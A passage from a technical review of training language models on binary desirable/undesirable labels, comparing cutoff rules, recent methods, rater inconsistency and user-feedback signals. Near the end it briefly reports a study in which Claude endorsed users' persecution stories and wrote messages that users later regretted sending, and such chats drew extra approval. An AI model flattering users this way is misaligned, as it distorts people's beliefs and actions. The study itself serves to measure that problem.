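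Wrong answers alone nearly matched PPO with one try and did better with 256. Training on right answers alone made the model repeat the solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer of the MATH problems even with many tries. (AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.)

The method can work without an anchor because the wrong answers come from the current policy. The loss is the policy's total probability of giving a wrong answer, which can't fall below zero, whereas the log-probability of a fixed set of rejected responses can fall without limit. Once the policy stops making a mistake, that mistake disappears from the training data. PMPO's language experiment also used new responses from the model, but it labelled two of every four as rejected however good they were, so training never stopped lowering the probability of some responses.

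The probability taken from a wrong token goes to the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.6 and the alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, the update changes their scores by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Unlikelihood training spreads probability in the same way. Its critics considered this a flaw, but Zhu and colleagues consider it a strength, because a model that is already good at maths tends to have the right token among its likely alternatives.

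Despite this protection, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Adding right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

If the method depends on what the model already finds likely, it should fail on unfamiliar tasks. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models tested almost always got wrong before training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

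| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Right and wrong answers | 71.0 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

On the maths problems, training on either class alone was enough. On the puzzles, right answers were rare, but each carried much more information than a wrong one. The models learned nothing from the wrong answers, presumably because ruling one out mostly made other wrong answers more likely.

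These results weaken a general argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). The paper argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses vary continuously with context, so telling a model what to avoid is the more efficient way to train it. This is plausible for safety, where a model that stops giving a harmful answer can usually give a harmless one instead. It fits logic puzzles less well, because they have one right answer and a great many wrong ones.

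*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during a critical phase of training, each extra negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. Near misses, which are plausible but wrong answers, helped far more than other negatives. Lowering the probability of a near miss changes the model's behaviour because the model might have written it, whereas an absurd answer was already very unlikely.

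*NFT* (2025) builds the anchor into the formula for the policy, using the same idea as PMPO's derivation. If a share s of the old policy's answers to a question are right, the old policy is a mixture of a policy that gives only right answers, π⁺, and one that gives only wrong answers, π⁻:

s π⁺ + (1 − s) π⁻ = π_old

Rearranging this gives π⁻ = (π_old − s π⁺)/(1 − s). Training fits this expression to the wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood, but the network being trained is π⁺, so making a wrong answer more likely under π⁻ makes it less likely under π⁺. Because π⁺ can't go below zero, π⁻ can only rise so far. With s = 0.25, a wrong answer can become at most a third more likely under π⁻ than under the old policy, which happens when its probability under π⁺ reaches zero.

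Wrong answers may affect a model differently when they are used alone than when they are part of a larger loss. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that negatives on their own steadily steer a model towards an implicit target. In DPO, they acted more like regularisation early in training and steered the model only later. In PPO and GRPO (a related algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt), they didn't consistently steer the model towards its final outputs.

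## Ways of dividing scores and comparisons into two classes

KTO, BCO and similar losses need responses already sorted into desirable and undesirable classes. A thumbs-up marks a response as desirable, but a score or a comparison doesn't specify a class, so whoever prepares the data has to choose a rule for assigning one. The ideal policy makes a response more likely exactly when its reward exceeds the prompt baseline, β log Z(x). A perfect rule would use this baseline as the threshold for every prompt, and practical rules are different guesses at that threshold.

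This example uses two prompts, with β = 1 and scores that equal the true rewards. The reference model's responses score 4 or 5 on the easy prompt and 1 or 3 on the hard prompt, with the two scores equally likely in each case. The baselines are log[(e⁴ + e⁵)/2] ≈ 4.62 for the easy prompt and log[(e¹ + e³)/2] ≈ 2.43 for the hard one. The table shows how four rules would classify the responses.

| Response | Ideal change in probability | Winner and loser of each pair | Only a 5 is desirable | Dataset median (3.5) | Median of each prompt |
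|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, 5 | × 1.46 | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable |
| Easy prompt, 4 | × 0.54 | Undesirable | Undesirable | Desirable (wrong) | Undesirable |
| Hard prompt, 3 | × 1.76 | Desirable | Undesirable (wrong) | Undesirable (wrong) | Desirable |
| Hard prompt, 1 | × 0.24 | Undesirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Undesirable |

No single cutoff classifies all four responses correctly, because the 4 would have to fall below it and the 3 above it. A cutoff between 1 and 3, or between 4 and 5, misclassifies one response. A cutoff at the median misclassifies two, the same number as labeling every response desirable.

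### Where the ideal boundary lies among the scores

Splitting responses at the median puts half in each class, but it can misclassify many of them even when they all answer the same prompt. With QRPO's quantile reward, a response's reward is its percentile among the reference model's responses, so the prompt baseline is also a percentile. The baseline is the 54th percentile at β = 1, the 77th at β = 0.1 and the 95th at β = 0.01, and it approaches the 50th only when β is so large that the policy hardly moves. At β = 0.1, a median split therefore puts the 27% of responses between the 50th and 77th percentiles in the wrong class. The ideal policy would make a response just above the median about one-fifteenth as likely as before, but labeling it desirable trains the policy to make it more likely.

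With raw scores, the boundary can be much higher. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the baseline is 1/(2β) above the mean. At β = 1, this is the 69th percentile. At β = 0.1, it is five standard deviations above the mean, which the reference model exceeds about once in 3.5 million responses.

The best argument for a lower cutoff is that nobody could train on classes that unbalanced. A median split still teaches the policy to prefer better responses, and a developer can repeat it on new samples. If training moved all of the policy's probability to the top half of the responses, the median of a new sample would be the old 75th percentile. But a single median split of a fixed dataset is a compromise, and it doesn't estimate the prompt baseline.

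### Calling winners desirable and losers undesirable

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned each comparison into two KTO examples by labeling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They describe this as a naive assumption and expect that a more careful conversion would work better. The rule is correct only if the prompt baseline lies between the two responses' scores. It always does in the example above, because each prompt has only two possible scores. With scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3, as in the NCA example, the baseline is 7.03. Three of the six possible pairs don't include the 8, so both of their responses belong in the undesirable class, and the rule wrongly labels the winner desirable.

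Quantile rewards give a rough estimate of how often this happens. If the boundary is at quantile q, two random responses to a prompt fall on opposite sides of it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% at β = 1 and 35% at β = 0.1. When both fall on the same side, one of the two labels is wrong, so the rule mislabels 25% of responses at β = 1 and 32% at β = 0.1. Splitting the same prompt's responses at their median would mislabel 4% at β = 1 and 27% at β = 0.1.

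KTO still learned from labels made this way. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response from each UltraFeedback pair, half the data, the KTO model scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BBH, while DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1 with all the pairs. UltraFeedback's usual pairs also suit the rule better than random pairs, because the winner is the best of four responses. If the reference model had written all four, they would all fall below the boundary 9% of the time at β = 1 and 35% of the time at β = 0.1.

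A response that appears in several comparisons may win some and lose others. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to image generators as Diffusion-KTO and trains on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images. It counts an image as desirable if anyone preferred it at least once, however many other comparisons it lost. An image that lost its only comparison is undesirable, even if the other image was excellent. This rule gives 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. The undesirable class is larger because one image can beat several others.

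### A fixed cutoff

Jung and colleagues counted a response as a thumbs-up only if its helpfulness score was 5, whether it came from GPT-3.5 Turbo or one of two Llama-2 chat models. This assumes that a 5 means the same thing for every prompt and model.

The cutoff also helped create the mismatch between the prompts in the two classes, which BCO's distribution matching is meant to correct, because GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom scored 5 on language tasks and question answering. A lower cutoff for those prompts would have reduced the mismatch before training. KTO, which has no such correction, did not improve StableLM-2 on the data from either Llama-2 model.

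A fixed cutoff is easier to defend when the score has a meaning outside the dataset, for example when reaching the cutoff means that a program passed all of its tests.

### Threshold-Guided Optimization

Bai and colleagues let the data choose the cutoff. Their method, Threshold-Guided Optimization or TGO, works as follows:

1. Score every response, usually with a reward model.
2. Set the cutoff τ to a percentile of all the scores, by default the median.
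3. Set the label l to 1 if the response's score s is at least τ, and to 0 otherwise.
4. Give the response a confidence weight, w = 1 + c|s − τ|.
5. Train the policy on the weighted cross-entropy

−w [ l log σ(h(x,y)) + (1 − l) log σ(−h(x,y)) ]

where h is the implicit reward. With c = 0, this is the plain cross-entropy behind BCO, without the reward shift or distribution matching. If the scored data came from some other model, Bai and colleagues suggest estimating τ from a smaller set of responses that the reference model generates. That is sensible, because the prompt baseline also depends on the reference model's responses.

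The weights can limit the damage from a bad cutoff. With the default c = 5 and a cutoff of 3.5, the mislabelled 4 and 3 in the example each have a weight of 3.5, compared with 8.5 for the 5 and 13.5 for the 1. The mislabelled responses are half of the total but have only 24% of the weight. This works because they are near the cutoff. If an easy prompt had responses scoring 9 and 10 with the same cutoff, the 9 would count as desirable with a weight of 28.5, although the ideal policy would make it less likely.

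The weights also depend on the scorer's units. The image scorer HPSv2.1 gives averages between about 0.24 and 0.30 in these experiments, so a difference of 0.02 is substantial, but it adds only 0.1 to the weight. On PickScore, where averages are around 21, a difference of 1 adds 5. Unlike the regression losses, TGO uses the score to set only how strongly training raises or lowers the implicit reward, so even a response barely above the cutoff has no target at which its implicit reward should stop rising.

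### What TGO's guarantees cover

Bai and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the trained parameters converge to those that minimise the TGO loss on unlimited data. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. They note that both results concern the TGO loss, not the regularised objective it approximates. Both results also assume a unique minimiser. A minimiser may not exist if every response has one fixed label, because a flexible policy can keep reducing the loss by making undesirable responses ever less likely.

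Bai and colleagues also try to connect the labels to the ideal policy by bounding the chance that a label differs from the ideal one, but their bound needs another term for the gap between the dataset's cutoff and each prompt's baseline. As stated, the bound depends only on the error in estimating the percentile and the noise in the scores. In the example with two prompts, the median is known exactly and the scores have no noise, but half of the labels are wrong. Without the extra term, the bound holds only when the cutoff and the baselines sort the responses in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that a single cutoff may work poorly when scores vary a lot between prompts.

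### TGO compared with Diffusion-KTO

For the main comparison, Bai and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. The table gives average scores from five automatic judges on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. Diffusion-DPO is DPO adapted to image generators.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.35 | 0.247 | 26.84 | 0.113 | 5.33 |
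| Fine-tuning on desirable images | 20.68 | 0.272 | 27.04 | 0.502 | 5.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.78 | 0.259 | 27.45 | 0.343 | 5.38 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 20.94 | 0.281 | 27.48 | 0.638 | 5.51 |
| TGO | 21.05 | 0.286 | 27.62 | 0.670 | 5.55 |

TGO scored higher than Diffusion-KTO on all five measures, and did so again on two other sets of prompts. The margins are small. On ImageReward, TGO's lead is about 6% of Diffusion-KTO's gain over the starting model. Two of the weaker baselines, AlignProp and DSPO, may have failed to train, because their scores are exactly the same as the starting model's on two of the three sets.

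Both methods used the same two classes of images, so this comparison tests the loss and gives little evidence about the cutoff. A more relevant experiment used 10,000 prompts with one scored image each. TGO raised Stable Diffusion v1.4's ImageReward score from 0.14 to 0.35, while fine-tuning on only the desirable images raised it to 0.23. With another generator, Meissonic, the advantage nearly disappeared. TGO raised the score from 0.82 to 0.94, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.92. On video, TGO scored −1.18 and KTO scored −1.37 (higher is better), but the same reward model produced both the training scores and these evaluation scores.

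The confidence weights seem to help. In head-to-head tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, c = 5 beat c = 1 59% to 67% of the time, depending on the judge. Raising c to 10 gave mixed results. Bai and colleagues didn't report a run with c = 0, which would have shown what the weights add to a plain median split.

### A median split that isn't half and half

Pick-a-Pic contains comparisons, so Bai and colleagues converted them to scores by counting each image's wins, then split the images at the median score. They report 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. Their rule can't produce these numbers, because it counts images at the median as desirable and would therefore put at least half of the images in that class, not 26%.

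The counts are identical to those for Diffusion-KTO, where a single win makes an image desirable. If 74% of the images have no wins, the median number of wins is zero and every image is at or above it, so the published rule would put all 928,068 images in the desirable class. Requiring a score strictly above the median gives the reported split, so the experiment probably used that rule or reused Diffusion-KTO's classes.

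With a cutoff of zero wins, the confidence weights would act mainly as class weights, which is quite different from their stated purpose. Every undesirable image would be exactly at the cutoff and have a weight of 1, while an image with one win would have a weight of 6. The desirable class would have at least twice the total weight of the undesirable class, despite being about a third of its size. This weighting could account for some of TGO's lead over Diffusion-KTO.

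Bai and colleagues also varied the percentile. These are the results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Percentile p | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.93 | 0.276 | 27.44 | 0.491 | 5.66 |
| 0.3 | 21.09 | 0.284 | 27.62 | 0.682 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 21.13 | 0.288 | 27.72 | 0.673 | 5.63 |
| 0.7 | 20.97 | 0.269 | 27.58 | 0.383 | 5.58 |
| 0.9 | 20.89 | 0.266 | 27.82 | 0.339 | 5.53 |

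If 74% of images have no wins, the cutoff is zero at the first four percentiles, so the classes are the same at all four. But the differences on ImageReward between these runs look too large to be random variation. Bai and colleagues must have used another score or applied the percentile differently, and they don't explain which.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the best cutoff is between the 30th and 50th percentiles, and that setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low. But raising the cutoff also shrinks the desirable class, to about 10% of the images at p = 0.9, and TGO has no separate class weights to compensate. This imbalance could explain why the results seem to contradict the calculation that puts the ideal boundary above the median. An experiment that kept the total weight of each class constant would show whether the boundary or the imbalance caused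 the decline at high cutoffs.

### A cutoff learned from a small set of comparisons

A developer with a few comparisons and many unlabelled responses can use the comparisons to set the cutoff. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SSPO. SSPO scores a response by β times the policy's average log-probability per token, without a reference model. SimPO, a pairwise loss, uses the same score.

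At each training step, SSPO does the following:

1. Score the winners and losers in a batch of comparisons, and fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each group's scores.
2. Find the cutoff δ that would misclassify the fewest of them, assuming that half of the unlabelled responses are good.
3. Blend δ into a moving average, so that it doesn't jump from batch to batch.
4. Label each unpaired response as winning if its score r is above δ and as losing otherwise. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
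5. Update the policy on the SimPO loss for the comparisons and on −log σ(r − δ) or −log σ(δ − r) for the pseudo-labelled responses.

The comparisons dominate at first, and their weight then decays towards their share of the data, which was below 1% in the smallest experiment.

If the winners' and losers' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff is the midpoint between the two averages, as in BCO's reward shift. In the two-prompt example, the rule would give a cutoff with one mistake. This is better than the median, but a single cutoff still can't give each prompt its own boundary.

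Lee and colleagues support the cutoff with a theorem. Suppose there are n comparisons, the losers' scores have mean μ_l and the winners' scores have a higher mean, μ_w. Suppose also that extreme scores are no more common than under bell curves with standard deviations σ_l and σ_w. Choose distances t₁ and t₂ such that

n [exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)] ≤ α

If μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂, then this value separates every loser from every winner with probability at least 1 − α. The proof bounds the probability that a single score falls that far from its mean, then adds the bounds for all 2n scores.

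The condition is hard to meet. With 611 comparisons, α = 0.05 and equal standard deviations, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5 standard deviations, so the two means must be about 9 standard deviations apart. At that distance the groups hardly overlap and finding a cutoff is easy. If the means were 2 standard deviations apart, the best cutoff would misclassify 16% of the responses. Lee and colleagues' plots show heavy overlap early in training, and they describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for the stage when the model has learned to separate the groups. The theorem also covers only the responses in the comparisons, while the pseudo-labels are given to responses from another dataset.

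The main experiment used 611 or 6,113 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a supervised fine-tuning dataset. The table gives length-corrected win rates for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | 611 comparisons | 6,113 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| SimPO, plus fine-tuning on all unpaired responses | 25.1 | 27.3 |
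| DPO, plus fine-tuning on all unpaired responses | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SSPO did better with 611 comparisons than DPO, SimPO or KTO did with ten times as many. Nearly all of this advantage comes from having the UltraChat responses, since DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on all of them, good or bad, came within 0.5 points of SSPO. SimPO with fine-tuning is a closer control because SSPO uses SimPO's loss for the comparisons. Compared with it, the pseudo-labels added 1.6 and 2.7 points. On Llama-3-8B with 611 comparisons, SSPO scored 14.8 and the strongest baseline scored 14.9, but SSPO led by 4 points with 6,113.

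A policy that labels its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it assigns a high probability to a bad response, that response gets a high score and a winning label, and training makes it even more likely. Giving the human comparisons most of the weight early on reduces this risk. A toy experiment with lists of random words, where the shorter word was always better, tested the effect of wrong comparisons. With half of the labels in 10 comparisons reversed, so that they carried no information, SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy. With 100 such comparisons, it reached 56.3%. Because the labels carried no information, the 75.7% is probably due to chance or the choice of settings.

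### A cutoff for each prompt

If each prompt has several scored responses, each prompt can have its own cutoff, such as the median of its scores. In the two-prompt example, the medians are 4.5 and 2, and they classify all four responses correctly. NCA's soft labels and PMPO's choice of the best two responses out of four are versions of this idea. A per-prompt cutoff assumes that the scored responses resemble what the reference model would write.

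That assumption matters most when every sampled response is bad. Suppose four sampled answers to a dangerous request are all harmful, even though the reference model refuses half the time. The true baseline includes the refusals, so it is higher than all four scores. The median of the four falls among them, so training makes the least harmful answers more likely. A fixed cutoff for the whole dataset would put all four in the undesirable class. Because safety has an absolute standard, a response could be required to score above both the median and the fixed cutoff to count as desirable.

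With one response per prompt, a developer would have to set the cutoff using scores from similar prompts. Bai and colleagues suggest that cutoffs conditioned on the prompt may suit such varied data, but they don't test any. A developer could predict the usual score for a prompt, as DRO's value function does, and call a response desirable if it scores above the prediction. A cruder version would use separate medians for coding, writing and other topics. Either method would correct for differences in difficulty between topics but not within them.

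### Dropping or down-weighting the middle

Scores near the cutoff are the easiest to misclassify. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 1, a response whose true score is 0.5 from the cutoff is mislabeled 31% of the time, and one 2 away is mislabeled 2% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to extreme scores when using KTO with ratings, and TGO's confidence weights do the same.

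A stronger version leaves out the middle altogether. SSRM, a semi-supervised method that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps a pseudo-labelled pair only if its reward model is more than 80% confident, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires a reward gap of at least 1.39. With Mistral-7B, SSRM reached win rates of 14.9 and 16.2, well below SSPO. But the two methods also differ in their data and training procedure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the middle.

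This approach assumes that distance from the cutoff measures how certain the label is, which is reasonable for noise but not for differences between prompts. In the two-prompt example, dropping every score within 1 point of the median removes the 4 and the 3, the two mislabelled responses. The remaining labels are all correct, but every example from the easy prompt is now desirable and every example from the hard prompt is undesirable. The policy can then predict the class from the prompt alone, which is the problem that BCO's distribution matching is meant to correct. Dropping the middle scores separately for each prompt would avoid this, but it requires several responses per prompt.

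### Labelling functions instead of whole programs

All of these rules give a whole response one label, even if most of it is good and one part is bad. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* divides programs into functions and labels each one separately, with a method called STEP-KTODER. A language model rewrites a known correct solution as several functions and writes tests for each. The model in training then fills in the function bodies eight times per problem. To label a function, the software inserts it into the correct solution, leaves the other functions unchanged, and runs the function's tests. A function without a valid test gets no label.

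The loss adds the usual KTO term for the whole program to the average of the KTO terms for its functions. Each function has its own log ratio, summed over its tokens.

Suppose a program has four functions and only the last is wrong. Ordinary KTO lowers the probability of all four. The function labels only partly offset this for the three correct ones. If both terms use the same β and class weights, each function's term is a quarter as strong as the whole-program term at the start of training. The net downward push on each correct function is then 75% as strong as under ordinary KTO, and the push on the faulty one is 125% as strong.

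The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two hard programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | Qwen 3B, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | DeepSeek 6.7B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| KTO | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

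BigCodeBench Hard has only 148 problems, so the gain over KTO is two problems for Qwen and one for DeepSeek. But the method beat KTO on both benchmarks in three repeated runs. On easier benchmarks, the two methods were nearly equal.

The evidence for the labels themselves is stronger. When the researchers replaced the functions labelled as wrong in failing programs with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs then passed. Replacing the same number of functions chosen at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled as correct repaired 1.2%.

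Much of the benefit seems to come from cases where the two kinds of label disagree, such as when a program passes its tests but contains a function that fails the function's own tests. This can happen when the program's tests miss an unusual input. Ignoring the disagreements lowered Qwen's scores to 11.5 and 11.9, close to its scores with ordinary KTO.

The researchers also tried labeling the functions with GPT-5.4 mini instead of running tests. Its labels matched the test results for 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. These rates and the overall agreement of 73.2% imply that about half of the functions were faulty, while the model labeled about 71% as faulty. In effect, its standard for a correct function was too strict, and the policy trained on its labels did worse, especially on the two hard benchmarks.

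## Why raters and users do not supply a stable boundary

People use different thresholds for what counts as a good response, just as GPT-5.4 mini and the software tests did, and a thumbs-up doesn't record which threshold the person used. Because every method of sorting responses into classes relies on such judgements, its cutoff can't be more stable than they are.

### A label as a measurement

Examiners who grade essays face the same problem, and they have a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, that separates the quality of the work from the habits of the grader. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this model for human-graded tests. In the model, the log odds that a grader gives one score instead of the score just below it equal the writer's ability minus the difficulty of the question, the severity of the grader and a threshold for that score.

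For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's response, a simple version is

log [P(thumbs-up)/P(thumbs-down)] = quality − severity

A rater's severity is the quality at which they approve a response half of the time. If a response has a quality of 1, a lenient rater with a severity of −1 gives it a thumbs-up 88% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 2 does so 27% of the time. A developer can't tell from one thumbs-up whether the response was good or the rater was lenient. Estimating severity requires several ratings from each person, on responses that other people have also rated. Developers can get these from paid raters but not from a user who clicks once.

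A rater's severity affects both responses in a comparison equally, so it cancels in the difference between them, just as the prompt baseline does in DPO.

Severity can also change over time. If a rater's severity rises by 1 during a long session, a response that would have had an even chance of approval at the start has a 27% chance at the end. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models assume a rater is equally severe with everyone and that the order of the ratings doesn't matter.

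Comparisons are not perfectly stable either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The other 32% probably includes some changes to "about the same" as well as reversals.

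Raters sometimes do share a scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. Correlation does not reflect how severely each rater scores, since a rater who always scores one point lower than another still correlates perfectly with them. A measure that does count such differences was 0.996 for the average of all nine raters, which implies about 0.97 for a single rater. Agreement this close is easier to reach when the responses differ widely in quality.

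High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, because raters can share a bias. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes this point and adds that raters of different severity should disagree. Each rater does need to apply a consistent standard, so that a model can correct for their severity.

### Ties and middling responses

Much of the disagreement between raters is about whether either answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of disagreements between two of the remaining five, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one.

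Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have no neutral option, so a response exactly at a rater's boundary is labeled desirable half of the time and undesirable the other half, more or less by chance. At the start of training, KTO and BCO give this label as much weight as one on an outstanding or dreadful response. If many people rate the same response, the opposing labels largely cancel out. In a log with one label per response, they can cancel out only across similar responses.

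### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons favour the same responses. Thirteen people rated single responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item, then checked whether the higher-rated response also won the comparison. They repeated the test on a much larger scale with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge.

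| Result for a pair | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of the pairs that people judged. Only 14% of all pairs were outright reversals; in the other disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The 41% agreement is still poor, because unrelated ratings and comparisons with the same overall shares of ties and wins would have matched 33% of the time. When both methods produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

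Some of this is disagreement between people, because different groups did the rating and the comparing. That can't explain the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did both. Its ratings and comparisons agreed only slightly more often than the 38% expected by chance, although the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs in a smaller test.

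Raters also score a response differently when they see a second one beside it. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings for pairs of responses shown together and separately, and the two sets of ratings implied different winners 58% of the time. They think raters attend to different qualities in the two settings. In one example, raters who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who saw the denser one alone marked it down for density and for not following the instructions.

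Whether people judge by rating or by comparison also affects which trained system looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. An experiment that evaluates losses only by pairwise win rates may therefore favour models trained on pairwise data.

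### What single ratings keep

Ratings are cheaper than pairwise comparisons. Scoring five responses to a prompt takes five judgements, while comparing every pair takes ten. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo (about $6 per thousand) and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each run in both orders (about $13 per thousand).

Ratings also keep information about absolute quality. If two prompts each have a winner and a loser, comparisons don't record whether one loser was nearly right and the other useless. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two responses to different prompts answered its own prompt better. On helpfulness prompts, agreement was 68.8%, compared with 70.1% when both responses answered the same prompt. On summaries of Reddit posts, agreement was 62% across different posts and 69% for the same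 post. People can therefore judge quality across prompts, though somewhat less consistently for summaries.

This extra information has limited value for the usual training objective, because the ideal policy doesn't depend on the overall level of reward on a prompt. But unlike comparisons, a measure of absolute quality can show that every response to a prompt is unsafe, or that the model needs new examples because even its best attempt failed.

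### Who leaves feedback, and what silence means

Unlike paid raters, users decide whether to rate at all. *Reading Between the Lines* and Han and colleagues found feedback on well under 1% of messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users leave thumbs feedback.

Low response rates do little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, but unequal click rates distort the measured approval rate. Suppose satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 2% of the time. If 8,000 of 10,000 responses satisfy their users, the log contains 40 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. An 80% approval rate then appears as 50%, which is the boundary for a loss with equal class weights. Different class weights could correct the error if the two click rates were known and constant, but no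 single set of weights can correct it everywhere if the rates vary by task, for example because annoyed programmers click more readily than people who dislike a poem.

The mix of people who leave feedback can also change. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The share that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the period. The analysis could not separate the effects of changes in the model, in users' behaviour and in who left feedback. One possible explanation is that models make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those mistakes disappear and other conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

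These potentially harmful conversations also received a thumbs-up more often than average. They included chats in which Claude endorsed a user's persecution story or wrote personal messages for the user to send word for word. The researchers found evidence that some users later regretted sending such messages, but a thumbs-up given at the time can't reflect that.

A missing label is ambiguous. The user may have been satisfied, indifferent or too annoyed to continue, or may never have noticed the feedback button. Developers can leave out unlabelled responses, treat a missing label as negative, or infer a label from what the user does next.

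Follow-up messages contain more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the detail is often specific to one user. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to find corrections and complaints in real conversations. A second model classified only 47.9% of these as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may still have been a good answer, but treating the message as a thumbs-down would put that recipe in the undesirable class.

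The wording of users' feedback is useful. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a large model the user's feedback, it fixed 89% of the problems, compared with 70% without the feedback. A smaller model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without. The automatic check behind these figures agreed only weakly with human judgement on real conversations, but feedback also helped on responses with deliberately inserted errors, where the check was more reliable. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), using the content of feedback for training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

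### Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback

At Meta, Han and colleagues labelled a response 1 if the user attached a heart to it and 0 otherwise, so a response with no reaction counted as negative. They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were most strongly associated with whether new users were still active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart rate was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts.

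The training set had a million examples. The team raised the share of hearts from about 0.1% to 10% and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with cross-entropy to predict them. On new conversations, the model scored a response with a heart higher than one without one 85% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from the topic, since hearts are more common in friendly chats and personal writing.

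Nearly every response labelled 0 had received no reaction from the user. Using these labels directly in KTO would put most ordinary good answers in the undesirable class. Han and colleagues avoided this by using the prediction as a score. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the policy and trained it on the one with the best score, so only the ranking within a prompt mattered.

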